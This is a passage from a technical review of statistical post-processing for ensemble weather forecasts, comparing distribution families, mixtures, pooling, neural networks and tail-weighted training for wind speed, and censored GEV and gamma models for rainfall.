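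Separate fits also leave less data for the upper tail. Of a station's 100 training days, only about ten exceed its own 90th percentile, and at a sheltered station perhaps none exceeds 9 m/s. The GEV's shape parameter has to be estimated from this limited data, and errors in it strongly affect the probabilities of exceeding high thresholds. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) pools stations in groups to have more data for extremes. But errors in the shape cannot be the whole explanation, because the log-normal has no shape parameter and did worse than the GEV.

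Calm stations may explain the log-normal's poor performance. It gives almost no probability to near-calm wind, so fitting it to many light winds widens the distribution, mostly in the upper tail. With a mean of 2.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, the log-normal gives a 0.5% chance of wind above 9 m/s, about 50 times the truncated normal's. The log-normal had scored better than the truncated normal in Germany, where winds were stronger.

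Neither explanation accounts for why the truncated normal took the lead only after day 3. The ensemble's spread may become more useful with lead time, as the ensemble's range contained 52% of the observations one day ahead and 86% fifteen days ahead. This would favour the truncated normal, which uses the ensemble variance, over the GEV, which does not. Lerch and Thorarinsdottir had dropped the variance from the GEV after tests on German forecasts from early 2010, when the one-day ensemble was far too narrow. However, Baran and colleagues tried several measures of ensemble spread in the truncated GEV's scale and still found the ensemble mean best.

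The threshold also matters, because 6 m/s is the 90th percentile in the global data but an ordinary wind speed in Germany, where the 90th percentile is 10 m/s. The global scores above 6 m/s therefore mostly concern moderate winds and do not show how the families would rank for gales. One could separate most of these causes by fitting all four families to the 1,059 stations with the same spread rule, once in pooled groups and once station by station.

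## Combining a light tail with a heavy one

The truncated normal often suits ordinary winds but has a light upper tail, while the heavier-tailed families can overstate the chance of strong wind. Forecasters have tried three ways of combining the two kinds of distribution. In regime switching, each forecast uses a single family, chosen according to how windy the ensemble is. In a mixture, every forecast is a weighted average of two distributions, and the forecaster estimates the weight together with the other coefficients. In two-step combination, the forecaster fits each family separately, then averages the forecasts.

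### Switching families at a threshold

Lerch and Thorarinsdottir proposed regime switching for their German forecasts. If $f_{\text{med}}$ is the ensemble median and $\eta$ is a fixed threshold, the predictive distribution function is

$$F=\begin{cases}F_{\text{TN}}, & f_{\text{med}}<\eta,\\ G_{\text{GEV}}, & f_{\text{med}}\ge\eta.\end{cases}$$

They fitted the truncated normal only to training days with a median below the threshold, and the GEV only to the rest.

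To choose $\eta$, they calculated the mean CRPS for a range of thresholds on data from February to April 2010, before the test year began. The best value was 7.5 m/s, and any threshold between 7 and 8 m/s gave almost the same test scores. In the test year, 7.5 m/s was roughly the 80th percentile of the ensemble medians, and about 18% of the forecasts used the GEV.

Training each part separately requires a lot of data. In Germany, the GEV gets 18% of the pooled training data, about 1,200 pairs of forecast and observation. In Hungary, a threshold that sends 4% of cases to the heavy tail would leave only 17 pairs to train it, so *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* uses the whole training set for both parts.

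That study also tested a switch from the truncated normal to the log-normal, with a new threshold for each data set and each pair of families. The table gives the mean CRPS in m/s, with the single families for reference.

| Data and heavy-tailed family | Threshold (m/s) | Cases using it | Switching | Truncated normal alone | Heavy-tailed family alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, GEV | 7.3 | 19% | 1.033 | 1.045 | 1.034 |
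| Germany, log-normal | 8.0 | 14% | 1.033 | 1.045 | 1.037 |
| Pacific Northwest, GEV | 5.2 | 40% | 1.105 | 1.114 | 1.100 |
| Pacific Northwest, log-normal | 5.7 | about 33% | 1.105 | 1.114 | 1.114 |
| Hungary, GEV | 5.0 | 15% | 0.735 | 0.738 | 0.737 |
| Hungary, log-normal | 6.9 | 4% | 0.737 | 0.738 | 0.741 |

In Germany, switching improved the mean CRPS by about 1% over the truncated normal. The gain was larger for winds above 15 m/s, where the threshold-weighted CRPS fell by 7%, from 0.042 to 0.039 m/s. The GEV alone reached 0.041 m/s.

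In the Pacific Northwest, the GEV alone had a better CRPS than switching between the GEV and the truncated normal. The GEV beat the truncated normal at every threshold there, so using the truncated normal on calmer days lost part of the GEV's advantage.

### Is it the tail or the extra coefficients?

The two German switches had the same mean CRPS and threshold-weighted scores above 10, 12 and 15 m/s, to three decimals. That is surprising if the heavy tail is the reason for the improvement, because the log-normal and the GEV have quite different tails. On its own, the log-normal was no better than the truncated normal above 15 m/s.

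Part of the gain may come from the split itself, because separate training gives windy days their own bias correction and rule for the spread, whatever the distribution family. A switch between two truncated normals with separate coefficients would show how much this contributes, but neither study tested one. In Hungary, where both parts were trained on the same data, switching improved on the truncated normal by at most 0.003 m/s.

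Switching also did little to improve the coverage of the German prediction intervals. The 96% intervals contained 92.2% of the observations with the truncated normal alone, 92.5% with the switch to the log-normal and 92.9% with the switch to the GEV. This is not surprising, because most forecasts were still truncated normals.

The advantage of switching over using the GEV alone shrank quickly with lead time. In the forecasts of Lerch and Thorarinsdottir, switching beat the GEV above 10 m/s by 0.004 m/s one day ahead, 0.002 two days ahead and 0.001 three days ahead. At one day ahead it also beat the GEV at most stations with an average wind below 7 m/s, but there was no clear pattern at windier stations.

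### The jump at the threshold

A small change in the ensemble can switch the family and so change the forecast abruptly. With the invented coefficients from the earlier example, $\xi=0.1$, and an ensemble whose mean and median are 7.5 m/s and whose variance is 1, the truncated normal just below the threshold has $\mu=7.53$ and $\sigma=2$. The GEV just above it has $\mu=6.66$ and $\sigma=1.28$. Both forecasts have a mean of about 7.5 m/s and a standard deviation of about 2 m/s, but the chance of wind above 15 m/s is 0.009% under the truncated normal and 0.65% under the GEV, about 70 times as high.

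Two neighbouring stations with medians of 7.4 and 7.6 m/s could therefore receive very different gale probabilities, and the probability at a single station could change just as sharply from one model run to the next. The jump hardly affects the CRPS, since both probabilities are small, but it matters to anyone who uses them to make decisions.

A fixed threshold also cannot follow changes in the weather model. Baran and Lerch tried re-estimating it for each forecast date as a fixed quantile of the ensemble medians in the training period. According to *Mixture EMOS model for calibrating ensemble forecasts of wind speed*, this took more computing time without significantly improving the forecasts. Another drawback given in the paper is that the forecaster has to choose the quantity that triggers the switch. The ensemble median worked on these data sets but might not work for another ensemble.

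### A mixture with jointly estimated weights

The same paper replaces the switch with a mixture whose density is

$$f(y)=\omega f_{\text{TN}}(y)+(1-\omega)f_{\text{LN}}(y),\qquad 0\le\omega\le1 .$$

Both components use their usual link functions, and the forecaster estimates their coefficients and $\omega$ together. The forecast changes smoothly with the ensemble.

A mixture's probability of exceeding any speed is the weighted average of its two components' probabilities, and at high speeds most of it comes from the component with the heavier tail. On the windy day from the earlier example, an equal mixture gives slightly more than half the log-normal's chance of wind above 20 m/s.

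The mixture has 9 coefficients for the German ensemble, four for each component plus the weight, and 23 for the Pacific Northwest ensemble, whose eight members are distinguishable. The mixture's CRPS has no exact formula and must be integrated numerically at every step of the search. This makes minimum CRPS estimation very slow, so Baran and Lerch also tried maximum likelihood.

Calibration was compared using the same flatness test that rejected the truncated normal and the log-normal in every random sample. The table gives each method's mean CRPS in m/s and the percentage of samples in which the test rejected it.

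| Forecast | Germany, CRPS | Rejected | Hungary, CRPS | Rejected | Pacific Northwest, CRPS | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to log-normal | 1.033 | 100 | 0.737 | 100 | 1.105 | 68 |
| Mixture, minimum CRPS | 1.030 | 68 | 0.736 | 0 | 1.105 | 47 |
| Mixture, maximum likelihood | 1.034 | 25 | 0.737 | 1 | 1.108 | 31 |

The mixture was clearly better calibrated than the switch, especially when fitted by maximum likelihood. In Germany, the 96% intervals of the maximum likelihood version contained 95.8% of the observations, but they averaged 8.7 m/s wide, against 6.4 m/s for the switch. The methods had nearly the same CRPS, though the switch did better for German winds above 10 m/s, scoring 0.191 m/s against 0.194 and 0.196 for the two mixtures.

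In paired tests on the German data, where negative statistics favour the minimum CRPS mixture, the statistic was −45.1 against the truncated normal and −4.7 against the switch. For the threshold-weighted CRPS above 10 m/s, the statistic against the switch was +6.3. Dividing by $\sqrt{228}$, the extreme correction for correlated stations described earlier, reduces the three statistics to −3.0, −0.3 and +0.4. The mixture's advantage over the truncated normal would remain significant after that correction, but neither difference between the mixture and the switch would.

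The weight is hard to interpret. In Germany, the two fitting methods produced daily weights with a correlation of only 0.06, yet the forecasts scored almost the same. Most of the components' parameters had correlations above 0.92. The truncated normal and the log-normal overlap so much near the centre that quite different weights can fit the data about equally well.

Lerch and Thorarinsdottir suggested attaching a generalised Pareto tail, the standard model in extreme value theory for the excess over a high threshold. Baran and Lerch tried a mixture of the truncated normal and the generalised Pareto, but it did worse than both the log-normal mixture and the simpler models. Hakvoort and colleagues later let the mixture weight depend on the forecast wind speed, which makes the mixture a gradual form of switching.

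A single family, the truncated GEV, can nearly match these switches and mixtures. Its mean CRPS was within 0.001 m/s of the best of them in Germany and Hungary, and better than all of them in the Pacific Northwest. For strong winds in Germany, however, switching did better. Baran and colleagues name the extra computation as a general disadvantage of switching and mixtures.

### Pooling finished forecasts

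In two-step combination, the forecaster first fits the truncated normal and the log-normal as usual, giving distribution functions $G$ and $H$, and then estimates only how to combine them. In the simplest version, the linear pool, the combined forecast is $\omega G+(1-\omega)H$.

Its CRPS follows from the definition. For any numbers $a$ and $b$, the square of $\omega a+(1-\omega)b$ equals $\omega a^2+(1-\omega)b^2-\omega(1-\omega)(a-b)^2$. Applying this at every wind speed gives

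$$\mathrm{CRPS}(\omega G+(1-\omega)H,\,y)=\omega\,\mathrm{CRPS}(G,y)+(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CRPS}(H,y)-\omega(1-\omega)\int\bigl(G(z)-H(z)\bigr)^2dz .$$

The pool therefore scores better than the weighted average of the two separate scores, whatever wind speed is observed. For given weights, the gain depends only on how far apart the two forecasts are. For the truncated normal and the log-normal with mean 8 and standard deviation 2 m/s, the integral is about 0.0065 m/s, so an equal pool gains about 0.0016 m/s.

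The formula also gives the best weight. If $A$ and $B$ are the mean training scores of $G$ and $H$, and $D$ is the mean of the integral, the score is lowest at

$$\omega=\frac12+\frac{B-A}{2D},$$

or at 0 or 1 if this value lies outside that range. When $D$ is 0.0065 m/s, a lead of 0.0065 m/s in the training scores is enough to give one family all the weight. That is about 0.6% of a typical score, so the weight can swing widely on small differences.

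*Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* derives an equivalent formula and uses it for a fast "plug-in" version of the pool. This applies today's fitted coefficients to every training day, which replaces repeated numerical integration with a single round. The paper compares it with the ordinary linear pool and three more elaborate methods:

- The spread-adjusted pool replaces $z$ by $z/c$ in both distribution functions, where the forecaster estimates $c$. It addresses a known fault of linear pools, which widen the forecast when the components disagree. But the formula multiplies every quantile by $c$, so it shifts the centre as well as changing the width.
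- The beta-transformed pool passes the pooled probability through the distribution function of a beta distribution, which adds two parameters and can correct a curved PIT histogram.
- A Bayesian method averages over many such beta transformations and does not fix their number in advance.

The next table gives the mean CRPS in m/s. The Hungarian test period starts 43 days later than in the earlier comparisons, so its scores differ slightly from the earlier ones.

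| Forecast | Pacific Northwest | Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated normal | 1.114 | 0.735 |
| Log-normal | 1.113 | 0.740 |
| Linear pool | 1.111 | 0.735 |
| Linear pool, plug-in | 1.111 | 0.735 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 1.111 | 0.737 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 1.110 | 0.738 |
| Bayesian method | 1.106 | 0.738 |
| Jointly fitted mixture | 1.100 | 0.731 |

In the Pacific Northwest, the linear pool improved on its components by 0.002 to 0.003 m/s, close to what the formula suggests. All the pools also had flatter PIT histograms, because the two components had opposite errors. In Hungary, no pool beat the truncated normal. The spread-adjusted and beta-transformed pools scored worse than the linear pool, even though both include it as a special case. The paper suggests over-fitting as the cause, which is plausible with only ten stations.

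The jointly fitted mixture was the best method on both data sets. It can adjust each component to suit the other, whereas a pool combines components that are already fitted. Its lead in the Pacific Northwest calls for some caution, because it scored 1.100 m/s there, but the same kind of mixture, also fitted by maximum likelihood, scored 1.108 on the same cases in the earlier mixture study. That gap is larger than any difference between the pools. The GEV alone, not one of the components, also scored 1.100.

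Two-step combination is more useful for rainfall, where joint fitting had numerical problems. The components were a censored GEV and a gamma distribution shifted to the left and censored at zero. In the Pacific Northwest, the gamma model was the better component, with a mean CRPS of 2.198 mm. The linear pool lowered this to 2.189 mm and the beta-transformed pool to 2.184 mm. In Hungary, the gamma model alone was best, at 0.258 mm. The Bayesian method did worse than both components on both data sets, probably because it was not designed for forecasts with a positive probability of exactly zero.

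The gain from pooling grows with the difference between the forecasts, so pooling should help more when the components differ in more than their distribution family. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) pools wind speed forecasts from three weather models and finds the weights by solving a convex quadratic problem, which extends the formula above to many forecasts. Wessel and colleagues instead pool two versions of one post-processing model, one trained on the ordinary CRPS and the other on the threshold-weighted CRPS.

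## Neural networks and training for extremes

The earlier comparisons estimated each family's parameters from few inputs, usually just the mean and variance of an ensemble's wind speeds. A neural network can use dozens of weather variables and model their nonlinear effects and interactions. If it predicts the distribution's location and spread well enough each day, the choice of family might matter less.

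### Networks that output a distribution

A distributional regression network, or DRN, replaces the link functions of EMOS with a neural network. Rasp and Lerch introduced it for temperature in 2018. The network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and its last layer outputs the parameters of the forecast distribution, such as $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for a truncated normal. Training adjusts the weights to lower the mean CRPS, as in EMOS. To use another distribution family, the forecaster changes only the output layer and the CRPS formula.

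*Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* tested such a network on hourly gusts at 175 German stations in 2016, after training it on data from 2010 to 2015. The inputs came from 20-member ensemble forecasts up to 21 hours ahead. One network served all stations and learned a short list of numbers describing each station, so it could treat a mountain top differently from a valley.

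The researchers used only the truncated logistic because it had differed little from the truncated normal and truncated GEV in preliminary tests with EMOS. It resembles the truncated normal but has an exponential upper tail. The table compares three methods that use the truncated logistic against a network that assumes no distribution family and describes the quantiles with a flexible polynomial. The intervals should contain about 90.5% of the observations.

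| Forecast | Family | Inputs | CRPS (m/s) | Coverage (%) | Width (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | none | – | 1.33 | 47.9 | 2.85 |
| EMOS | truncated logistic | gust forecasts | 0.95 | 92.5 | 5.94 |
| Boosted EMOS | truncated logistic | many variables | 0.88 | 91.0 | 5.24 |
| DRN | truncated logistic | many variables | 0.84 | 91.5 | 5.05 |
| Polynomial network | none | many variables | 0.84 | 90.4 | 4.94 |

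Better inputs and a more flexible model lowered the CRPS by 12% without changing the distribution family. Removing the assumption of a distribution family did not lower it further on average. In paired tests for each station and lead time, the DRN was significantly better than the polynomial network in 47% of cases and significantly worse in 43%.

The choice of distribution family still affected calibration. All three truncated logistic methods had a slightly too heavy lower tail, whichever model supplied the parameters. A network can shift and stretch the forecast distribution each day, but it cannot give it a shape outside the family.

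Truncation also made training unstable when $\mu$ was very negative, because the density formula divides by the probability above zero, which is then tiny. The researchers therefore forced $\mu$ to be non-negative and saw no loss of accuracy. This limits a forecast's standard deviation to at most about 84% of its mean, which matters only on nearly calm days.

### Training on a weighted score

Changing the training score while keeping the same distribution family can also improve forecasts of strong wind. Wessel and colleagues fitted EMOS models by minimising the threshold-weighted CRPS. They used 48-hour forecasts from an 18-member ensemble at 124 British stations, with 21 months of training data and 15 months of test data.

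As with maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS estimation, the choice of score matters mainly when the model is wrong somewhere, because the score then determines where the model fits best.

A truncated normal might have to change a lot to match the probabilities of extreme wind, as the windy day from the earlier example shows. Suppose the GEV with $\xi=0.1$ is correct, so that the wind has a 4.3% chance of exceeding 15 m/s and a 0.61% chance of exceeding 20 m/s. A truncated normal matches both probabilities only with $\mu\approx1.8$ and $\sigma\approx6.8$, which gives it a mean of 6.1 m/s instead of 10 m/s.

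Something similar happens in real fits. When the 60-day training data of Kocsis and Baran included very strong winds, some truncated normal fits had a large negative location and a large scale, even though they were trained with the ordinary CRPS. Kocsis and Baran added a penalty on large coefficients to prevent this.

In the British data, Wessel and colleagues set the threshold at each station's 90th percentile. Weighted training improved the threshold-weighted CRPS by about 1.3% on average. It worsened the ordinary CRPS by 3.6% for the truncated normal and 2.9% for the truncated logistic, which has the heavier tail. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, the gain and the loss were both smaller.

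A compromise is to minimise

$$\mathrm{CRPS}+\gamma\,\mathrm{twCRPS},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the emphasis on strong winds. With $\gamma=20$, the truncated normal kept nearly all of its gain above the threshold, and its loss in the ordinary CRPS fell from 3.6% to 1.6%.

Weighted training also needs a lot of data. Wessel and colleagues refitted the model to random groups of stations and found consistent gains only in the larger groups. They found little benefit for single stations, even with 21 months of data.

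Multiplying the ordinary CRPS by a weight that grows with the observed wind creates the forecaster's dilemma in training, because it rewards a model for predicting strong winds too often. Wessel and colleagues trained a truncated normal this way. On days when the wind exceeded the station's 90th percentile, its CRPS was 26% better than after ordinary training. But the model predicted such winds far too often, and its Brier score was 18% worse over all days. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold and the outcome (1 or 0).

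### The Dutch comparison

Hakvoort and colleagues varied the distribution family, the model and the training score together. They forecast ten-minute average winds 48 hours ahead in the Netherlands, using observations from 47 stations, excluding three with many gaps. Their input was a single run of the Dutch weather service's model, so they had no ensemble spread to use. The 23,513 training observations came from the winter half-years between 2015 and 2017 and had a 95th percentile of 11.9 m/s. The test data came from the winter months of late 2018 to late 2019.

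They compared two kinds of model, each fitted to all stations together:

- The linear models calculated the location and scale from the forecast wind speed, pressure, turbulence, humidity and the height of the 500 hPa pressure level.
- The convolutional networks also read a map of forecast wind speeds around the station. This kind of network, common in image recognition, looks for spatial patterns.

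The linear models used the truncated normal, the log-normal, the GEV and mixtures of them. In the adaptive mixture, the weight of the truncated normal depends on the forecast wind speed $x$:

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta x)}} .$$

With the starting values $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=-1$, and $x$ in m/s, the truncated normal has 95% of the weight at 2 m/s, 50% at 5 m/s and 5% at 8 m/s. The weight shifts smoothly to the heavier-tailed family, without the jump that regime switching produces. Training did not always assign the heavier tail to stronger winds, so Hakvoort and colleagues had to restrict $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to enforce this.

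The training loss weighted each wind speed $z$ in the CRPS integral by $c+\Phi((z-m)/s)$, which rises smoothly from $c$ to $c+1$. An automatic search looked for values of $c$, $m$ and $s$ that gave good scores on both the ordinary CRPS and the threshold-weighted CRPS above 12 m/s.

#### Linear models

The heavier-tailed log-normal and GEV did not improve forecasts of extremes. After training on the ordinary CRPS, they were slightly better than the truncated normal between 1 and 12 m/s but worse at higher thresholds, the reverse of what Hakvoort and colleagues had expected. The GEV was very poor below 1 m/s, presumably because it can predict negative speeds. After training only on the part of the CRPS above 12 m/s, all three families had very similar Brier scores for wind above 15 m/s.

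The choice of training score affected the forecasts much more than the choice of distribution family. Training the truncated normal only above 12 m/s lowered its Brier score for the strongest winds by up to about 20%, but raised it by up to about 50% at moderate speeds. A smooth weight made both changes smaller. Above 15 m/s, the differences were very uncertain because there were few observations.

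#### Convolutional networks

The networks improved on the linear models by 10 to 15% in Brier score. Changing their training weight added about 5%, and only for strong winds. Up to 12 m/s, the best weighted networks showed no visible loss compared with networks trained on the ordinary CRPS.

The networks avoided the trade-off partly because their weights emphasised strong winds only mildly. The search chose a nearly flat curve for the networks, with a weight at 15 m/s only 1.4 times that at 3 m/s, whereas the two curves chosen for the linear models have ratios of about 10 and 50. When Hakvoort and colleagues trained the networks with the steepest curve, the forecasts became substantially worse at most speeds and no better near 15 m/s.

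The evidence on distribution families is also narrower for the networks. Hakvoort and colleagues abandoned the GEV because training with it was so unstable, and the search did not favour the log-normal alone. The final comparison was between a truncated normal and a mixture of the truncated normal and log-normal, and the two performed about equally well. Some mixture networks used only one family for strong winds, while others gave both about half the weight in every forecast.

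Because results varied between training runs, Hakvoort and colleagues trained ten networks and averaged their distributions, so the final forecast was not a pure truncated normal. Such an average has a heavier tail than a truncated normal with averaged parameters. If two networks forecast means of 9 and 11 m/s, both with a standard deviation of 2.5 m/s, averaging the distributions gives a 0.008% chance of wind above 20 m/s, while averaging the means gives 0.003%. The gust study averaged the parameters, which keeps the forecast in the same family of distributions.

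### Why heavy tails gained nothing here

The Dutch linear models did not show the gains that the GEV made in the German tests, although they also pooled the stations, and pooling should favour heavy tails.

The German and Dutch models differ partly in their rule for the spread. In the German tests, only the GEV widened with the forecast wind speed, whereas in the Dutch models every family could. The GEV lost its lead when all the families had the same inputs, which supports the earlier suspicion that much of that lead came from the spread rule.

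Hakvoort and colleagues suggest that their training method may have hidden real differences between families. They estimated the training score from random draws, 250 per forecast for the linear models and 1,000 for the networks, which rarely reach the tail. They also suggest that their observations, which were ten-minute averages, may suit the truncated normal better than daily maxima do. The Dutch results therefore weaken the case for heavy tails more for ordinary wind speeds than for maxima, where the German gains arose.

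### Training for a calibrated tail

A good score above a threshold does not guarantee calibrated probabilities there. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* therefore added a penalty for miscalibration above 12.5 m/s, roughly the 97.5th percentile. The penalty is zero if the wind exceeds the threshold as often as forecast and if the exceedances are spread over the forecast's upper tail as they should be. The study used the same 124 British stations, but with 72-hour forecasts and three kinds of model:

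- EMOS with a truncated normal, fitted to four groups of stations.
- A DRN with a truncated normal.
- A generative network, which assumes no family and produces 250 random wind speeds as its forecast.

The researchers trained each kind of network 100 times from different random starting points. After ordinary CRPS training, the DRNs had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but their tails ranged from reasonably calibrated to severely miscalibrated purely because of chance in training. Someone comparing two families using one trained network each could easily mistake this random variation for a difference between the families.

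Dropping the family did not solve the problem, since all 100 generative networks were miscalibrated for strong winds. EMOS had too light a tail.

The next table shows the percentage improvement over ordinary CRPS training when the loss also included five times the tail penalty or five times the threshold-weighted CRPS. Negative values mean worse performance. The network results are averages over the 100 runs.

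| Model and added term | CRPS | twCRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS, tail penalty | −4.77 | −1.16 | −187 | 65 |
| EMOS, twCRPS | −0.09 | 0.12 | −14 | 45 |
| DRN, tail penalty | −0.12 | −0.73 | −16 | 2 |
| DRN, twCRPS | −0.11 | 0.28 | 10 | 49 |
| Generative, tail penalty | −0.98 | −2.03 | −42 | 57 |
| Generative, twCRPS | −0.15 | 0.43 | 1 | 49 |

The −187% looks alarming because EMOS was very well calibrated overall to begin with. In absolute terms, calibration improved more in the tail than it worsened elsewhere.

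Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS gave the better trade-off. It nearly halved the tail miscalibration of all three models and worsened the CRPS by at most 0.15%. The threshold-weighted CRPS itself improved by less than half a per cent, so that score alone does not reflect most of the benefit. The two truncated normal models gained about as much as the generative one. When a distribution family seems to have the wrong tail, part of the problem can therefore be how the forecaster estimates its parameters.

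### A penalty for wide intervals

*Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* instead trains networks to give narrower forecasts. Its loss is the CRPS plus 0.006 times the width of the central 96% interval. The networks forecast temperature at 122 European stations using normal distributions, with 2017 for training and 2018 for testing. Across five network designs, the intervals became 8.2 to 12.5% narrower and the CRPS improved slightly. In one design, the width fell from 6.61 to 5.96 °C, the CRPS from 0.949 to 0.943 °C and the coverage from 94.4% to 92.2%.

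A short calculation suggests that the penalty would cause most of this narrowing even in a perfect forecaster. Suppose the truth is normal with standard deviation 1, and the forecast has the correct mean and standard deviation $s$. The expected loss, with an interval width of $4.14s$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{1+s^2}-\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi}+0.006\times4.14\,s .$$

The minimum is at $s=1$ without the last term and at $s\approx0.917$ with it, so the best strategy is to understate the uncertainty by about 8%. This lowers the coverage of the 96% interval to about 94% but raises the CRPS by only 0.2%. The small improvement in the measured CRPS must come from something else, perhaps the shifts in the mean that the researchers also observed.

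For wind, the same narrowing would matter most in the upper tail. On the windy day, reducing the truncated normal's standard deviation by 8% cuts the chance of wind above 20 m/s to about a fifth of its former value. The penalty would therefore make the upper tail even lighter, when the weighted scores are meant to correct a tail that is already too light.

### AI weather models and general forecasting models

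The same distribution families still apply when AI produces the weather forecasts. In Kocsis and Baran's comparison, the raw AI ensemble had a CRPS about 4% worse than the physics-based ensemble at all lead times. After post-processing with the truncated normal, the physics-based forecasts were significantly better only for the first four days and on day 15.

With both ensembles, the truncated normal was significantly worse than quantile regression at the 95th percentile after day 7, and the gap grew with lead time. Kocsis and Baran did not test a heavier-tailed family, so the cause could be the tail of the truncated normal, its spread rule or the 60 days of training data per station.

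Choosing a distribution family is harder for general time-series models. Developers train them on many kinds of data so that they can forecast a new series, such as sales or electricity use, with little or no further training. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 50 of these models. If a model outputs the parameters of a distribution, its developers must choose the family before training, without knowing whether a user will forecast temperature or wind. Common choices are the normal, Student's t and negative binomial distributions and their mixtures. The normal and Student's t both give probability to negative wind speeds.

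Censoring such a forecast at zero removes the negative speeds but leaves the upper tail unchanged. Perez-Diaz and colleagues doubt that a single distribution family can be justified for all series. Models that output quantiles avoid choosing a family, but one trained on the 10th to 90th percentiles cannot give a reliable 99th percentile, which wind warnings often require.

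## Exact zeros, upper limits and other families

Most of the comparisons so far concern wind speed, which is rarely recorded as exactly zero and has no fixed maximum. Rainfall is often exactly zero, and the output of a solar or wind farm cannot exceed its capacity. These features rule out some of the families that work for wind speed.

### Why truncation fails for rain

Suppose a day has a 60% chance of staying dry and the rain, if it comes, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 3 mm. The expected rainfall is 1.2 mm and the standard deviation is 2.4 mm. No normal distribution truncated at zero can match these values, because its standard deviation is always below its mean. A log-normal can match both, with $\mu=-0.62$ and $\sigma=1.27$, but it gives only a 9% chance of less than 0.1 mm, whereas the true chance is 61%.

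Neither family gives any probability to exactly zero, so rainfall models use censoring instead.

### Scheuerer's censored GEV

Scheuerer starts with an ordinary GEV and calculates each forecast in four steps.

1. Summarise the ensemble with its mean $\bar f$, the share $p$ of members that are dry, and the mean absolute difference $D$ between members.
2. Set the GEV's mean to $m=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\bar f+\alpha_2\,p$ and its scale to $\sigma=\beta_0+\beta_1D$.
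3. Convert the mean to the location, which for $\xi=0$ is $\mu=m-0.577\,\sigma$.
4. Censor the result at zero, which makes $G(0)$ the chance of a dry period.

For example, if five runs give 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5 mm, then $\bar f=1.6$, $p=0.4$ and $D=1.92$. Scheuerer started the search for the coefficients from $\alpha=(0,1,-1)$, $\beta=(0.1,1)$ and $\xi=0$. These starting values give $m=1.2$, $\sigma=2.02$ and $\mu=0.03$, so the chance of no rain is $\exp(-e^{0.03/2.02})\approx36\%$ and the chance of more than 10 mm is 0.7%.

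One distribution therefore gives both the chance of rain and the amounts. When the runs differ more, the distribution widens in both directions, which can raise the chances of both a dry period and heavy rain.

Scheuerer tested the method on six-hour rainfall at about 1,130 German gauges in 2011, using a 20-member ensemble. The table shows the percentage improvement over the raw ensemble. Extended logistic regression fits a censored logistic distribution to the square root of rainfall. Bayesian model averaging gives each ensemble member its own curve, with a separate probability of no rain, and averages the curves.

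| Method | CRPS | Brier score, any rain | Brier score, over 5 mm | Brier score, over 15 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored GEV | 5.4 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Extended logistic regression | 5.2 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 2.4 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

The difference in CRPS between the censored GEV and extended logistic regression was not significant (p = 0.63). Better inputs helped more than the choice of family. Weather models often predict a shower in slightly the wrong place, so Scheuerer also used forecasts for all grid points within 60 km, with more weight on nearer ones. This raised the improvement in CRPS from 5.4% to about 7.2%, and an adjustment for the wetter climate of mountains raised it to 7.6%.

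Assuming a GEV distribution seems to have improved the forecasts for heavy rain but worsened them for light rain. Nearly all the gauges recorded more than 15 mm on fewer than 1% of days, yet the forecast probabilities for that threshold were reliable. The probabilities for 0.1 and 5 mm deviated systematically from the observed frequencies, possibly because the GEV's shape was too rigid.

### The censored, shifted gamma

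Before censoring, the GEV also has the same skewness for every forecast on a given day, because its skewness depends only on $\xi$, which does not vary between those forecasts. However, Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Statistical Postprocessing of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts by Fitting Censored, Shifted Gamma Distributions*, found that rainfall is strongly skewed when little rain is forecast and much less skewed when a lot is forecast.

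A gamma distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has shape $k=\mu^2/\sigma^2$, scale $\theta=\sigma^2/\mu$ and skewness $2\sigma/\mu$. The standard deviation of rainfall grows more slowly than its mean, so the skewness falls as the forecast amount rises.

Censoring a gamma distribution at zero would change nothing, because it has no probability below zero. The solution is to shift it to the left by an amount $\delta$ first. If $F_{k,\theta}$ is the gamma distribution function, the forecast is

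$$F(y)=F_{k,\theta}(y+\delta),\qquad y\ge0,$$

and zero for negative $y$. The chance of a dry period is $F_{k,\theta}(\delta)$.

For example, $\mu=2$, $\sigma=2$ and $\delta=1$ mm give an exponential distribution, with $k=1$ and $\theta=2$, and the chance of no rain is $1-e^{-1/2}\approx39\%$. If the mean rises to 10 mm and the variance to 20 mm², $k$ rises to 5 and $\theta$ stays at 2. The chance of no rain then falls to 0.02%, and the skewness before censoring falls from 2 to 0.9.

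Scheuerer and Hamill applied the distribution to 12-hour rainfall across the contiguous United States, again in steps:

1. Adjust the forecasts near each location so that their long-run distribution matches that of the observations.
2. Fit a censored, shifted gamma to the observed rainfall there for each time of year, which gives a long-run mean $\mu_{\text{cl}}$, spread $\sigma_{\text{cl}}$ and shift.
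3. Keep the shift and let the ensemble change the other two. In the simplest version,

$$\mu=\mu_{\text{cl}}\Bigl(a+b\,\frac{\bar f}{\bar f_{\text{cl}}}\Bigr),\qquad \sigma=c\,\sigma_{\text{cl}}\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\mu_{\text{cl}}}},$$

where $\bar f_{\text{cl}}$ is the long-run average of the ensemble mean. If the ensemble carries no information, $b$ goes to zero, $a$ and $c$ go to one, and the forecast becomes the long-run distribution.

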